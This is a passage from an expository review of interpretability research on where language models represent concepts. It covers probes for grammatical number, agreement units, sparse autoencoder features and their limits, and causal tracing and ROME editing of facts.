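*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) examines at which words in a sentence an English BERT stores whether the subject is singular or plural. Hao and Linzen masked the main verb in sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" and checked whether BERT gave "is" or "are" the higher probability.

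To find number, they trained a probe on activations at the subject, removed the direction it had found, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had up to eight perpendicular directions, b₁ to b_k. If an activation h has the value λⱼ along direction bⱼ, the intervention replaces it with

h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ_kb_k)

Setting α to 1 erases grammatical number, and setting α to 2 reverses it. The strongest results came from eight directions with α = 5, which reverses each value and makes it four times as large. This is a larger change than a real change of number would produce, though smaller values of α had the same kind of effect.

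BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time without intervention. When Hao and Linzen intervened at every word in layer 8 of 12, accuracy fell to 15.4%. Accuracy was 57.5% when they intervened only at the subject in that layer, so by then other positions also encoded grammatical number.

How far information about the subject's number had spread depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular. For such sentences, intervening at the subject alone brought accuracy close to zero in the embedding and the first six layers. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Here, intervening at "author" had no effect, nor did intervening at both words, so BERT must have copied the information to other positions.

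In the last layers, the directions found at the subject stopped working. Hao and Linzen then trained new probes at the position of the missing verb, and intervening there in layer 12 cut accuracy to 7.6%. Information about number therefore starts at the subject, spreads out in the middle layers if the sentence has several clues to number, and ends up at the position where BERT predicts the verb. They found the same pattern in 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting points.

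They also tested for side effects on words other than nouns and verbs and found none, whereas intervening along eight random directions made BERT's predictions for those words far worse. This shows that the number directions have no other important function at those words. It is weaker evidence about nouns and verbs, where the same directions might encode something besides number.

### Units that respond to agreement

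A language model might use the same units for number agreement in "these dogs" and in "the dogs bark". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested this in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical sentence, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks".

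Their units are the entries of the residual stream after each layer. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 3,072 entries each, or 86,016 units. For each unit, they took the activation at the last token of every sentence, ignored its sign, and calculated

t = (m_g − m_u) / √(s_g²/n + s_u²/n)

Here m_g and m_u are the average activation sizes on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, s_g² and s_u² are the variances, and n is the number of sentences of each type. The set for that phenomenon was the 1% of units with the highest t, or 860 units in this model.

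When they split the pairs for one phenomenon in half and chose units from each half, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their members. Sets for different phenomena overlapped less:

| Sets compared | Units in common |
|---|---|
| Two phenomena of determiner–noun agreement ("these dogs") | 69% |
| Two phenomena of subject–verb agreement ("dogs bark") | 40% |
| Two phenomena of anaphor agreement ("the girl saw herself") | 23% |
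| Different types of agreement | 15–23% |
| Agreement and grammar of other kinds | 6–8% |
| Agreement and an ill-fitting word in a grammatical sentence | 13% |
| Two random sets | 1% |

Phenomena in linguists' other groupings, such as those involving quantifiers, shared few units with each other. No unit was in the sets for all 67 phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that these models have no general-purpose units for grammar, but that agreement is a real category for them.

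The row about ill-fitting words weakens that conclusion. For this row, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar correct. The units that responded overlapped with the agreement units almost as much as some types of agreement overlap with each other (13% against 15%). Part of the sharing may therefore come from units that respond to any unexpected word.

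The method is also poorly suited to finding units that encode number itself. A unit that is at 2 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones has an absolute value of 2 in every sentence, grammatical or not, so its t is zero and the method misses it. The method instead finds units that respond to a violation. Because its units are single entries of the residual stream, it could also miss a direction that runs across many entries. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that other choices of axes might reveal more.

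To see whether the units matter, they chose units on half the pairs for a phenomenon, switched them off, and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence of the other pairs a higher probability. These are the average falls in accuracy over all phenomena and models, in percentage points:

| Ablation | Chosen units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
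| Top 1% set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Top 5% set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| Top 1% set to an average value | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Ablating the chosen units does more harm than ablating random ones in each case, but the difference is small in the last two. The effect also varies widely between models. Ablating the top 1% lowered the score of Google's Gemma-3-4B by 21 points and that of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model by less than one.

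The researchers tested each of these ablations only on the phenomenon they had used to find the units. They didn't switch off the units for agreement in "these dogs" and then test agreement in "the dogs bark", which would show whether those units also play a causal role in the second. The study shows that types of agreement share units and that each type depends to some extent on the units found for it.

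### Single units for French gender

Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) tested the same units on two constructions in a much smaller kind of network. For *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, they trained eight LSTMs on French Wikipedia. An LSTM reads one word at a time and stores information from earlier words in a set of memory units, of which these networks had 1,300. The researchers removed the units one at a time and tested gender agreement between nouns and adjectives ("la robe est bleue") and between nouns and participles ("la robe est tombée", the dress fell). Harder versions put a noun of the other gender in between, as in "la robe avec le sac est bleue".

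In each network, they found one to five units whose removal clearly damaged agreement, by more than 40% in some sentences with an interfering noun. In this case, the same units were essential for both adjectives and participles. In the network described most fully, one unit mattered for gender in general, another for the gender of plural nouns, and another for tracking the sentence's structure. In networks with different random starting points, agreement depended on different units, and their roles were divided differently.

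Removing the gender units damaged agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the weights produce masculine agreement by default when nothing signals feminine, or that masculine gender is spread more widely through the network. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar sign of a male default, though both findings are preliminary.

An LSTM may be more likely than a transformer to concentrate gender in a few units. It has to carry the gender of "robe" through every word until it reaches "bleue", whereas an attention head can access "robe" directly. Sukumaran and colleagues leave open whether transformers have comparable units.

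### Sharing across languages

A model trained on several languages could learn grammatical number once or relearn it for each language. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that in Gemma-3-4B, the agreement units for English and Russian overlapped by 10%, while those for English and Chinese overlapped by 2%, barely above the 1% expected by chance. The Chinese tests cover rather different grammar, such as the classifier required between a numeral and a noun, so we would expect less overlap.

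A comparison limited to subject–verb agreement in number avoids that problem. Among 90 languages, the overlap in units between two languages ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete syntactic data, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units. But related languages also tend to share words and endings, and this correlation can't separate the effect of these similarities from that of syntax.

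Learned features are shared much more than single entries are. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. They trained a probe on middle-layer activations for each grammatical concept, such as feminine gender or past tense, in each language. They also trained an SAE on each model, estimated how much each SAE feature influenced each probe, and kept the 32 most influential.

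For a given concept, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61%, not far above chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. The ranking also took into account how strongly each feature affected the probes, which partly explains why removing a quarter of the features lowered accuracy almost as much as removing all of them.

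The researchers trained the probes, which are not part of Llama, so these figures show that shared directions exist but not that Llama uses them. The SAEs may also overstate sharing, because they learned their features from mostly English text, where features specific to, say, Polish would rarely be useful.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the causal role of features separately, while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They set a single feature for gender, number or tense to an unusually high or low value. One feature was often enough to change the translation as intended, for example from a feminine pronoun to a masculine one, and the change seldom affected the other concepts. For some concepts, however, the intervention often failed. The right strength varied by concept and language, and some interventions produced nonsense. They also observed, anecdotally, that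 some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on Llama's output. Shared directions therefore seem to be more common than shared causal roles.

The features didn't completely separate gender from number. Masculine and singular had 41% of their shared features in common, compared with an average of 14% for pairs of values from different concepts. Many languages mark gender and number together. The French "il", for example, is both masculine and singular, and changing either property changes the word. Learning the combination may be more efficient for an SAE, as with the dictionary that had one entry per royal word.

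### Rules and stored associations

German definite articles test whether this sharing extends to a grammatical rule. The article depends on the noun's gender and on its case, which marks its role in the sentence (roughly, nominative for subjects, accusative for direct objects, dative for recipients and genitive for possessors). The singular has twelve combinations but only six articles:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
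|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

A model could choose an article by first working out gender and case, or by using stored associations between particular contexts and articles. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) looked for a difference between these two methods in six models with 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

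The researchers blanked out articles in sentences from German Wikipedia. For each blank, they computed the gradient for the correct article and the gradient for a chosen wrong one, such as "die" in place of "der". The difference between the two gradients indicates how the language model's weights would have to change for it to switch articles. A small network then learned to compress these gradients into one number and expand that number into a change in the weights. The researchers trained a separate network for each switch, always between two combinations of gender and case that differ in one but not both. They also trained each network to change nothing for the other combinations.

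Suppose such a change turns "der" into "die" for masculine subjects. If the model follows a rule, the effect should be limited to masculine subjects or shift the other masculine forms towards the feminine ones. If it stores associations with words, "die" might also replace "der" in the feminine dative and genitive, where "der" is the correct form. Drechsel and colleagues call this "spillover".

They found a mixture. One change, for example, taught GermanBERT to prefer "die" over "der" in the feminine genitive, raising the probability of "die" there by 1.9 percentage points. It also raised the probability of "die" by 0.7 points for masculine subjects, which differ in gender and case and share only the word "der" with the feminine genitive. Most effects were below one point because the researchers kept the changes small enough to preserve at least 99% of the model's performance on neutral text.

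The weights showed a similar pattern. For each change, Drechsel and colleagues listed the 1,000 weights it affected most. Among changes that swapped the same two articles in different cells, the most similar pair of lists shared between 75% and 90% of their weights, averaged over the models. In a control group of changes between different articles, the figure was 39%. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised at least some associations rather than relying purely on rules.

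This conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model that follows the rule perfectly still has to turn the result into a word, and it could use the same weights to produce "der" for a masculine subject and for a feminine possessor. Changing those weights would affect both uses, as observed, even if the model had memorised nothing in the steps before. The experiment is evidence against each cell of the table having its own separate weights.

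The spillover was also weaker in the largest model, a LLaMA with 3.2 billion parameters. This might mean that larger models depend less on associations, but an extra output layer added to LLaMA may have affected the result. LLaMA needed the layer because it processes text only from left to right, and a German article comes before the noun that determines it.

Testing models on made-up nouns would separate rules from memory more cleanly. A model that has seen an invented noun only as a subject with "der" can't have memorised the noun's object article, so it needs a rule to get from "der" to "den". Drechsel and colleagues cite similar tests of word endings, in which even strong models generalised unevenly.

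## Single neurons and learned features in larger models

Gender and number may be unusually easy to locate because many words mark them and many predictions depend on them. To find out whether other concepts are as easy to locate, researchers have to search for many concepts at once and decide beforehand which units to search. Most have used either the model's own neurons or the features that an SAE learns.

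### Concepts with a neuron of their own

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for more than 100 properties of text in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They limited each probe to at most k neurons in a layer, whereas an ordinary probe can use all of them, and lowered k from 256 to 1 to see how much accuracy fell.

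Choosing the best k neurons is difficult. Each layer of the smallest model has 2,048 neurons, which makes over a billion possible sets of three. The researchers therefore trained a probe on a promising set, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and trained again on those until few were left. They scored each probe by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and R is the share of true cases that it finds.

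A single neuron was enough to detect many properties of a whole text, such as its language. The models have neurons that are active on French and little else, and others for US patents or for code in the programming language Go. These neurons seem to serve partly to resolve ambiguous words. For example, many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responds to it only in Go.

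Setting a neuron for French to zero raised the smallest model's error on French text by 8% and left other kinds of text almost unaffected. In the largest model, removing a French neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. The effect is 40 times smaller, and the largest model has 43 times as many neurons. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but this is roughly what we would expect if French took up the same share of neurons in both. A neuron can therefore identify French reliably while supplying only a small part of what the model uses to process it.

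The probes also found single neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. The researchers read activations only at the surname, to limit clues from first names like "Mary". Yet ablating individual neurons had very little effect when the models classified people by gender, by occupation or as living or dead. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons may only respond to a fact the model has already computed, or that other neurons may do the same job. The second explanation fits Veloso and Schütze's experiment, where removing 50 neurons did change pronouns, though in a different model.

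A neuron can also score highly for a feature and still respond mostly to other text. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but those titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings. This can happen because titles are rare. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 titles and on 1% of 100,000 other tokens. In a test with equal numbers of titles and other tokens, 99% of its activations are correct. In the full text, only 9% are correct (100 of 1,100).

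### Concepts that share neurons

The early layers work differently. "Social security" is two tokens, and the phrase means something that neither word means alone. For each of 21 such phrases, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that respond to the phrase but not to its words in other combinations. On ordinary text, however, these neurons also respond to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three neurons nearly isolates "social security", because that phrase activates all three and other phrases rarely do.

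This code can represent many phrases with relatively few neurons. Each layer of the 1-billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons, which is enough for about 11 million groups of three in which no two groups share more than one neuron. If each phrase activated only its own group, the number of active neurons in that group would be 3 for that phrase and at most 1 for any other. A real layer couldn't detect that many phrases so cleanly. But the code suits two-word phrases, because only one can end at a given token, so the model never has to represent two at once.

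The phrase has a distributed representation, spread over neurons that it shares with other phrases, but a researcher can still locate it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the best 50 neurons identified the phrases better than the best 50 random combinations of neurons. Features in this part of the model therefore seem to align more with small sets of neurons than with arbitrary directions.

The difference between true and false statements was at the other extreme. Gurnee and colleagues expected to find a "falsehood" neuron, but probes with few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept rising until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, reaching 90% in the best layer. This could mean that the concept of truth is widely distributed, but they think it more likely that the probe picked up signs of an unexpected ending, in which case the models may have had no concept of truth.

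Probes needed fewer neurons in larger models to detect programming languages and facts about people. For parts of speech and two-word phrases, model size made little difference, and for some of the simplest properties, probes needed the fewest neurons in the smallest models. One possible reason is that larger models split a concept into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting in online posts. A probe for capitals would then need several neurons, even if each had a clear meaning.

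### Learned features in Pythia

Since so many neurons respond to unrelated things, Cunningham and colleagues tested whether SAE features are easier to understand. They used an automated procedure from OpenAI researchers. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on each token of other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

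The scores were modest. For example, the first five features in one dictionary for Pythia-70M scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. But on average, SAE features from the residual stream scored much higher than the stream's individual entries or random directions. They also beat the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. This advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4, another statistical method did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE features were hardly better than the alternatives.

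The scoring may partly explain the decline. GPT-4 saw only the text that activated a feature, while features in later layers are often easier to explain by the words they make more likely. In the MLP blocks, many SAE features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never became active, so a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons could have fewer usable features than neurons.

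Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the features locate a behaviour more precisely, using a task in which Pythia-410M has to keep track of names. After "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the right answer is "Bob". They ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and copied selected feature values from that run into the run on the original sentence. CausalGym uses the same kind of swap, but along one direction instead of several. They added features to the swap one at a time and measured how close the predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence.

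Changing SAE features brought the predictions equally close to the target with fewer changes, and a smaller total change, than changing PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so the advantage can't come only from having more directions to choose from. This is good evidence that learned features concentrate the information better than PCA directions do. However, more than one feature still had to be changed, and the experiment covered only one simple task.

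### Abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Anthropic trained much larger dictionaries, with up to about 34 million entries, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it was named in English, described in another language or shown in a picture. When the researchers fixed this feature at a very high value, the model identified itself as the bridge. Other features responded to errors in code or to flattery.

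Nanda cited these features against tailcalled, who replied that SAEs find features of text rather than of reality. The bridge feature weakens that reply because it responds to photographs as well as text, and a photograph shares no words with a sentence about the bridge. But it doesn't refute the reply, because a single feature can link many depictions of a thing without representing why the thing exists, and tailcalled would expect a good model of the thing to include that too.

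The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The SAE might have missed features for the other boroughs, or the model might have represented them through combinations of more general features.

### Random dictionaries

An interpretable feature might say more about the method than about the model. In 2026, researchers compared trained SAEs with versions in which they kept part of the SAE random and trained the rest. On several tests of interpretability, probing and causal editing, the partly random versions did about as well. In artificial data with known features, trained SAEs could also rebuild the activations well while recovering the features badly.

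This is the most damaging of the objections, because it applies to the tests that made SAEs seem convincing. Cunningham and colleagues had also compared their features with random directions, but those directions were easier to beat because nothing else had been trained to work with them. However, a tie with a random baseline could mean that the dictionary has found nothing or that the test is too easy, in which case a harder test might still separate the dictionary from the baseline.

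In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) propose a test based on which output tokens a feature makes more likely, which they calculate from the weights alone. A feature passes if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-9B makes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" more likely. About a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B pass.

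They then switched off 100 passing features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on a text that strongly activated it. They compared each with a failing feature of matched size at the same position. In 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer, the passing feature had the larger effect on the score of its associated token. The median effects ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for passing features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for failing features.

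A random direction seems unlikely to favour ten words for cold things. But the share of features that pass, a quarter, depends on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set the cutoff for each of the three measures at its median in one layer. In that layer, 12.5% of features would pass if the measures were independent and 50% if they always agreed. The ablation test also favours features that act directly on output tokens, because it measures that direct effect. Liu and Deng's evidence supports only a minority of features and doesn't show what the rest do.

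### Different dictionaries, different units

Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs don't find a unique and complete list of basic features. When they added entries from a large dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations, some of the new entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. They also trained a second SAE on the first SAE's dictionary directions. It split many of them into simpler parts, so that an entry for Einstein became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

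Cunningham and colleagues had seen a hint of the same problem. When they varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no sudden bend that would indicate a correct number of active features. They took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is right, but said confirming it would take many more experiments.

If they are right, the number of features Einstein takes depends on which dictionary someone chooses. This would rule out the ambitious goal of using SAEs to list everything a model represents, but it would weaken claims about particular concepts much less. A direction that changes "she" to "he" does so whether or not another dictionary would divide it in two, and researchers can compare the two versions by their effects.

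A more specific problem is feature absorption, which *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measures in one of its eight tests for SAEs. It affects pairs of concepts where one implies the other, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose a model gives these two concepts perpendicular directions, and both are equally active on the word "pig". A single entry that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the activation at a lower penalty than two separate entries, as in the dictionary that had one entry per royal word. The entry for mammals then stays off for pigs but still responds to cows.

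These gaps can be arbitrary. A feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the other 5% for no obvious reason. Similarly, a feminine feature might stay off for "queen" because a separate feature for queens has absorbed the feminine meaning. If a researcher studying gender ablated the feminine feature, the model could still call queens "she", and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model has a redundant copy of gender.

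The problem in this example is in the dictionary, because the model does have a direction for mammals, which a probe could find. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem by learning dictionaries of several sizes, one inside another. The smallest has to rebuild the activations with few entries, which encourages it to learn general concepts. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, and in the usual range of sparsity the Matryoshka type did best on five of the eight tests, including absorption. It rebuilt the activations slightly less accurately than other types, so researchers using the standard measure of quality would have chosen a type that did worse on those five tests.

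Even so, simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. If researchers can name a concept in advance, an SAE may be the wrong tool for deciding whether that concept is found in a specific part of the model.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

SAEs also fail to capture part of every activation. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream after layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction of it, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, so the reconstruction had lost information that the later layers needed. A perplexity of 25 means the model predicts about as well, on average, as an even guess among 25 tokens.

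A common measure can make such losses look small. It compares the model's average error with the reconstruction, H*, to its normal error, H, and to its error when researchers set the whole activation to zero, H₀:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Measured as the natural logarithm of perplexity, the error is 3.69 with the reconstruction and 3.22 without it. If setting the activation to zero raised the error to 10, the SAE would recover 93% of the loss, even though its reconstruction increases perplexity by more than half.

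Researchers can keep this error from distorting an experiment. In the name-tracking task, the swap changed only the selected features, so whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct stayed in the activation. Later SAE designs also reconstruct activations more accurately. But any remaining error could contain more of the concept under study, so a successful intervention can show that a feature carries gender without showing that the rest of the activation carries none.

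### Groups of features across layers

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped features that become active together in different layers. They ran Gemma-2-2B on prompts such as "The capital city of China is" and recorded the five most active SAE features at each token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After they removed features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, the remaining linked features formed small groups. Some groups corresponded to a country and others to a relation, such as "capital of".

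Removing the group for China made the model answer with other capitals, most often Madrid. The researchers could also remove one group and strengthen another, for example making the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria. The table shows how often this produced the intended answer when they changed the concept (a country or a word), the relation, or both.

| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
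|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries, whole groups | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Facts about countries, one feature each | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Deng and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that populations of features represent concepts. But the single features did surprisingly well, and the groups added only 10 to 15 percentage points. Still, even 83% doesn't show that one feature carries nearly all of the model's representation of a country. Karvonen and colleagues point out that strengthening a few important features can be enough to change an answer, even when many others also carry the concept. Removing features is a stricter test of whether researchers have found all the features that carry it.

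It is also unclear how spread out the groups are. Information stays in the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer has its own SAE, so a single direction for China could appear as a different feature in each SAE. Cunningham and colleagues found that features in successive layers often have similar meanings and point in similar directions. Two features that are both active only on the word "China" also have a correlation of 1, whatever they represent. This may be why some groups for the word "beautiful" included features that seemed to be about Scotland.

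The groups for most countries began in the first layer, while those for relations were mostly in the last quarter to half of the network. Most groups were fairly specific. Removing those for country facts left the model's accuracy at 100% on other country facts and 93% on translation, but removing those for verbs lowered accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

For countries, these results weaken the claim that concepts resist localisation, because a small set of features controls the answers, though the set spans many layers. The results for verbs support the claim, because attempts to switch the model to synonyms, antonyms or the past tense failed every time when the verb stayed the same. When the researchers changed the verb too, 2% of the attempts at synonyms worked and none of the others did. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle these relations. Some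 failures may also come from the method, because the researchers selected groups partly by hand and replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions at every layer.

### Concepts on curves

Some concepts may need more than one direction. The months of the year form a cycle, and a model could place them on a circle, 30° apart, with January at 30° and November at 330°. These two months have the same horizontal coordinate (cos 30° = cos 330° ≈ 0.87), so they can't be distinguished along that direction alone. Any other single direction also gives some pairs of points on the circle the same value, but two directions together identify every month.

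Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, looked for concepts without assuming that they are directions. They recorded the activations of 100,000 tokens of English text in each layer of nine models, then compressed them to 50 dimensions with a method designed to keep neighbours together. They then searched for dense clusters of at least 50 tokens, which can have curved shapes. They counted each cluster as a concept and treated tokens outside the clusters as noise.

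Across layers and models, a median of 45% of tokens fell into a cluster. The share declined from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. The large share of unassigned tokens doesn't show that most concepts are spread out, because the method would miss many compact ones. A concept that occurs on fewer than 50 of the 100,000 tokens can't form a cluster. Clusters also capture combinations of properties better than individual properties. For example, "queen" is both feminine and singular, so it might fall into a cluster of feminine singular nouns even if neither gender nor number has its own cluster.

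Specht and colleagues used the clusters mainly to compare layers and models. Their measure distinguished neighbouring layers from distant ones more sharply than three alternatives. This is weak evidence for curved concepts, since a measure based on PCA, which is linear, came second, ahead of the other non-linear measure. They didn't test whether single directions fail to capture the clusters, or whether changing an activation's position within a cluster changes the model's output.

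How much the languages shared depended on the model. In Qwen3-4B, English sentences and their Mandarin translations shared 24.5% of their cluster membership, compared with 19.6% for shuffled translations. In GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, the figures were almost equal, at 14.1% and 14.0%.

Curved concepts would be evidence against the idea that a single direction can represent any concept. They give little support to the broader claim that concepts are hard to locate, because a circle needs only two dimensions out of thousands. A concept would be much harder to locate if its curve ran through hundreds of dimensions, but these clusters don't show how often that happens.

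### A workspace for reportable content

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and other researchers presented evidence that a language model has a shared workspace, which holds content that the model can report. Such a workspace would weaken tailcalled's third premise as it applies to activations, because content from different sources would gather in a common form that many later computations can use. The commenter who argued from reuse had also predicted such a common form.

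The finding wouldn't mean that each concept has its own location in the workspace, since many concepts could share the same neurons and directions. It also wouldn't apply to weights, or to information that affects a model's answers but that the model can't report. A model could represent "king" in the workspace while writing about a king, and still depend on thousands of scattered associations to determine what the king does next.

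## Finding, editing and removing knowledge in the weights

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's activations. Facts are a more direct way to study the weights, because a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown" doesn't contain the answer. If a model continues with "Seattle", that fact must be stored somewhere in its weights from training. Researchers have tried to find such facts, rewrite them and delete them, and these three kinds of experiment often give different results about where a fact is.

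### Tracing a fact through the model

To find which activations carry a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, they used the normal prompt and saved every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which usually made the model give a wrong answer.
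3. In the restored run, they added the same noise but put one saved activation back, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish.

The score for that activation is the amount of probability it brings back:

recovery = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of MLP blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

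They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. To check this, they restored activations while keeping the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring an early layer then had almost no effect, so its effect must normally depend on the MLP blocks above it.

Even the best single activation recovers less than half of what the noise removed. Like a probe's success, a high score at layer 15 doesn't show that that layer produced the information.

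### Rewriting one association

Tracing tests activations, so Meng and colleagues tested the weights separately with a method called rank-one model editing (ROME). ROME treats the second matrix W of an MLP block as a memory. The activations of the block's neurons form a key k, and the block's output is the value v = Wk. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME needs a key for the Space Needle and a value that makes the model output "Paris".

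The key k\* is the average of the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle", over 50 short random introductions. To find the value v\*, the program searches for a block output that makes the model answer "Paris" while leaving its continuations of "Space Needle is a" nearly unchanged. It then changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C, which summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, limits the damage to other facts. Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and the key for Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, is (0.6, 0.8). Without C, the market would receive 60% of the change, because the dot product of the two keys is 0.6. If C is built from these two keys, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with the market's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the edit doesn't change the market's location.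 A real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so some interference remains.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements that initially had a low probability under the model. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and how often it still gave the true answer a higher probability for related subjects that the edit should not have affected.

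| Method | New answer, edited prompt | New answer, rephrased prompts | True answer, related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| The same, with a limit on the change | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| Editing "knowledge neurons" | 29% | 28% | 73% |

ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where the average tracing scores were also high. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that these layers store the facts.

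The edit is local in that it changes only one matrix, but in GPT-2 XL it changes nearly all of that matrix's roughly 10 million weights. The whole change can still be specified with 8,000 numbers, because it is the product of a column and a row.

### Why tracing scores don't show where to edit

If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where that fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time instead of comparing averages. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could already complete correctly. For each fact, they calculated tracing scores and tried ROME separately in nine layers. They measured the success of an edit by

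rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, gives 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%.

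The gain was tiny partly because ROME nearly always succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. But the researchers also found small gains with weaker editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is the same input that tracing uses.

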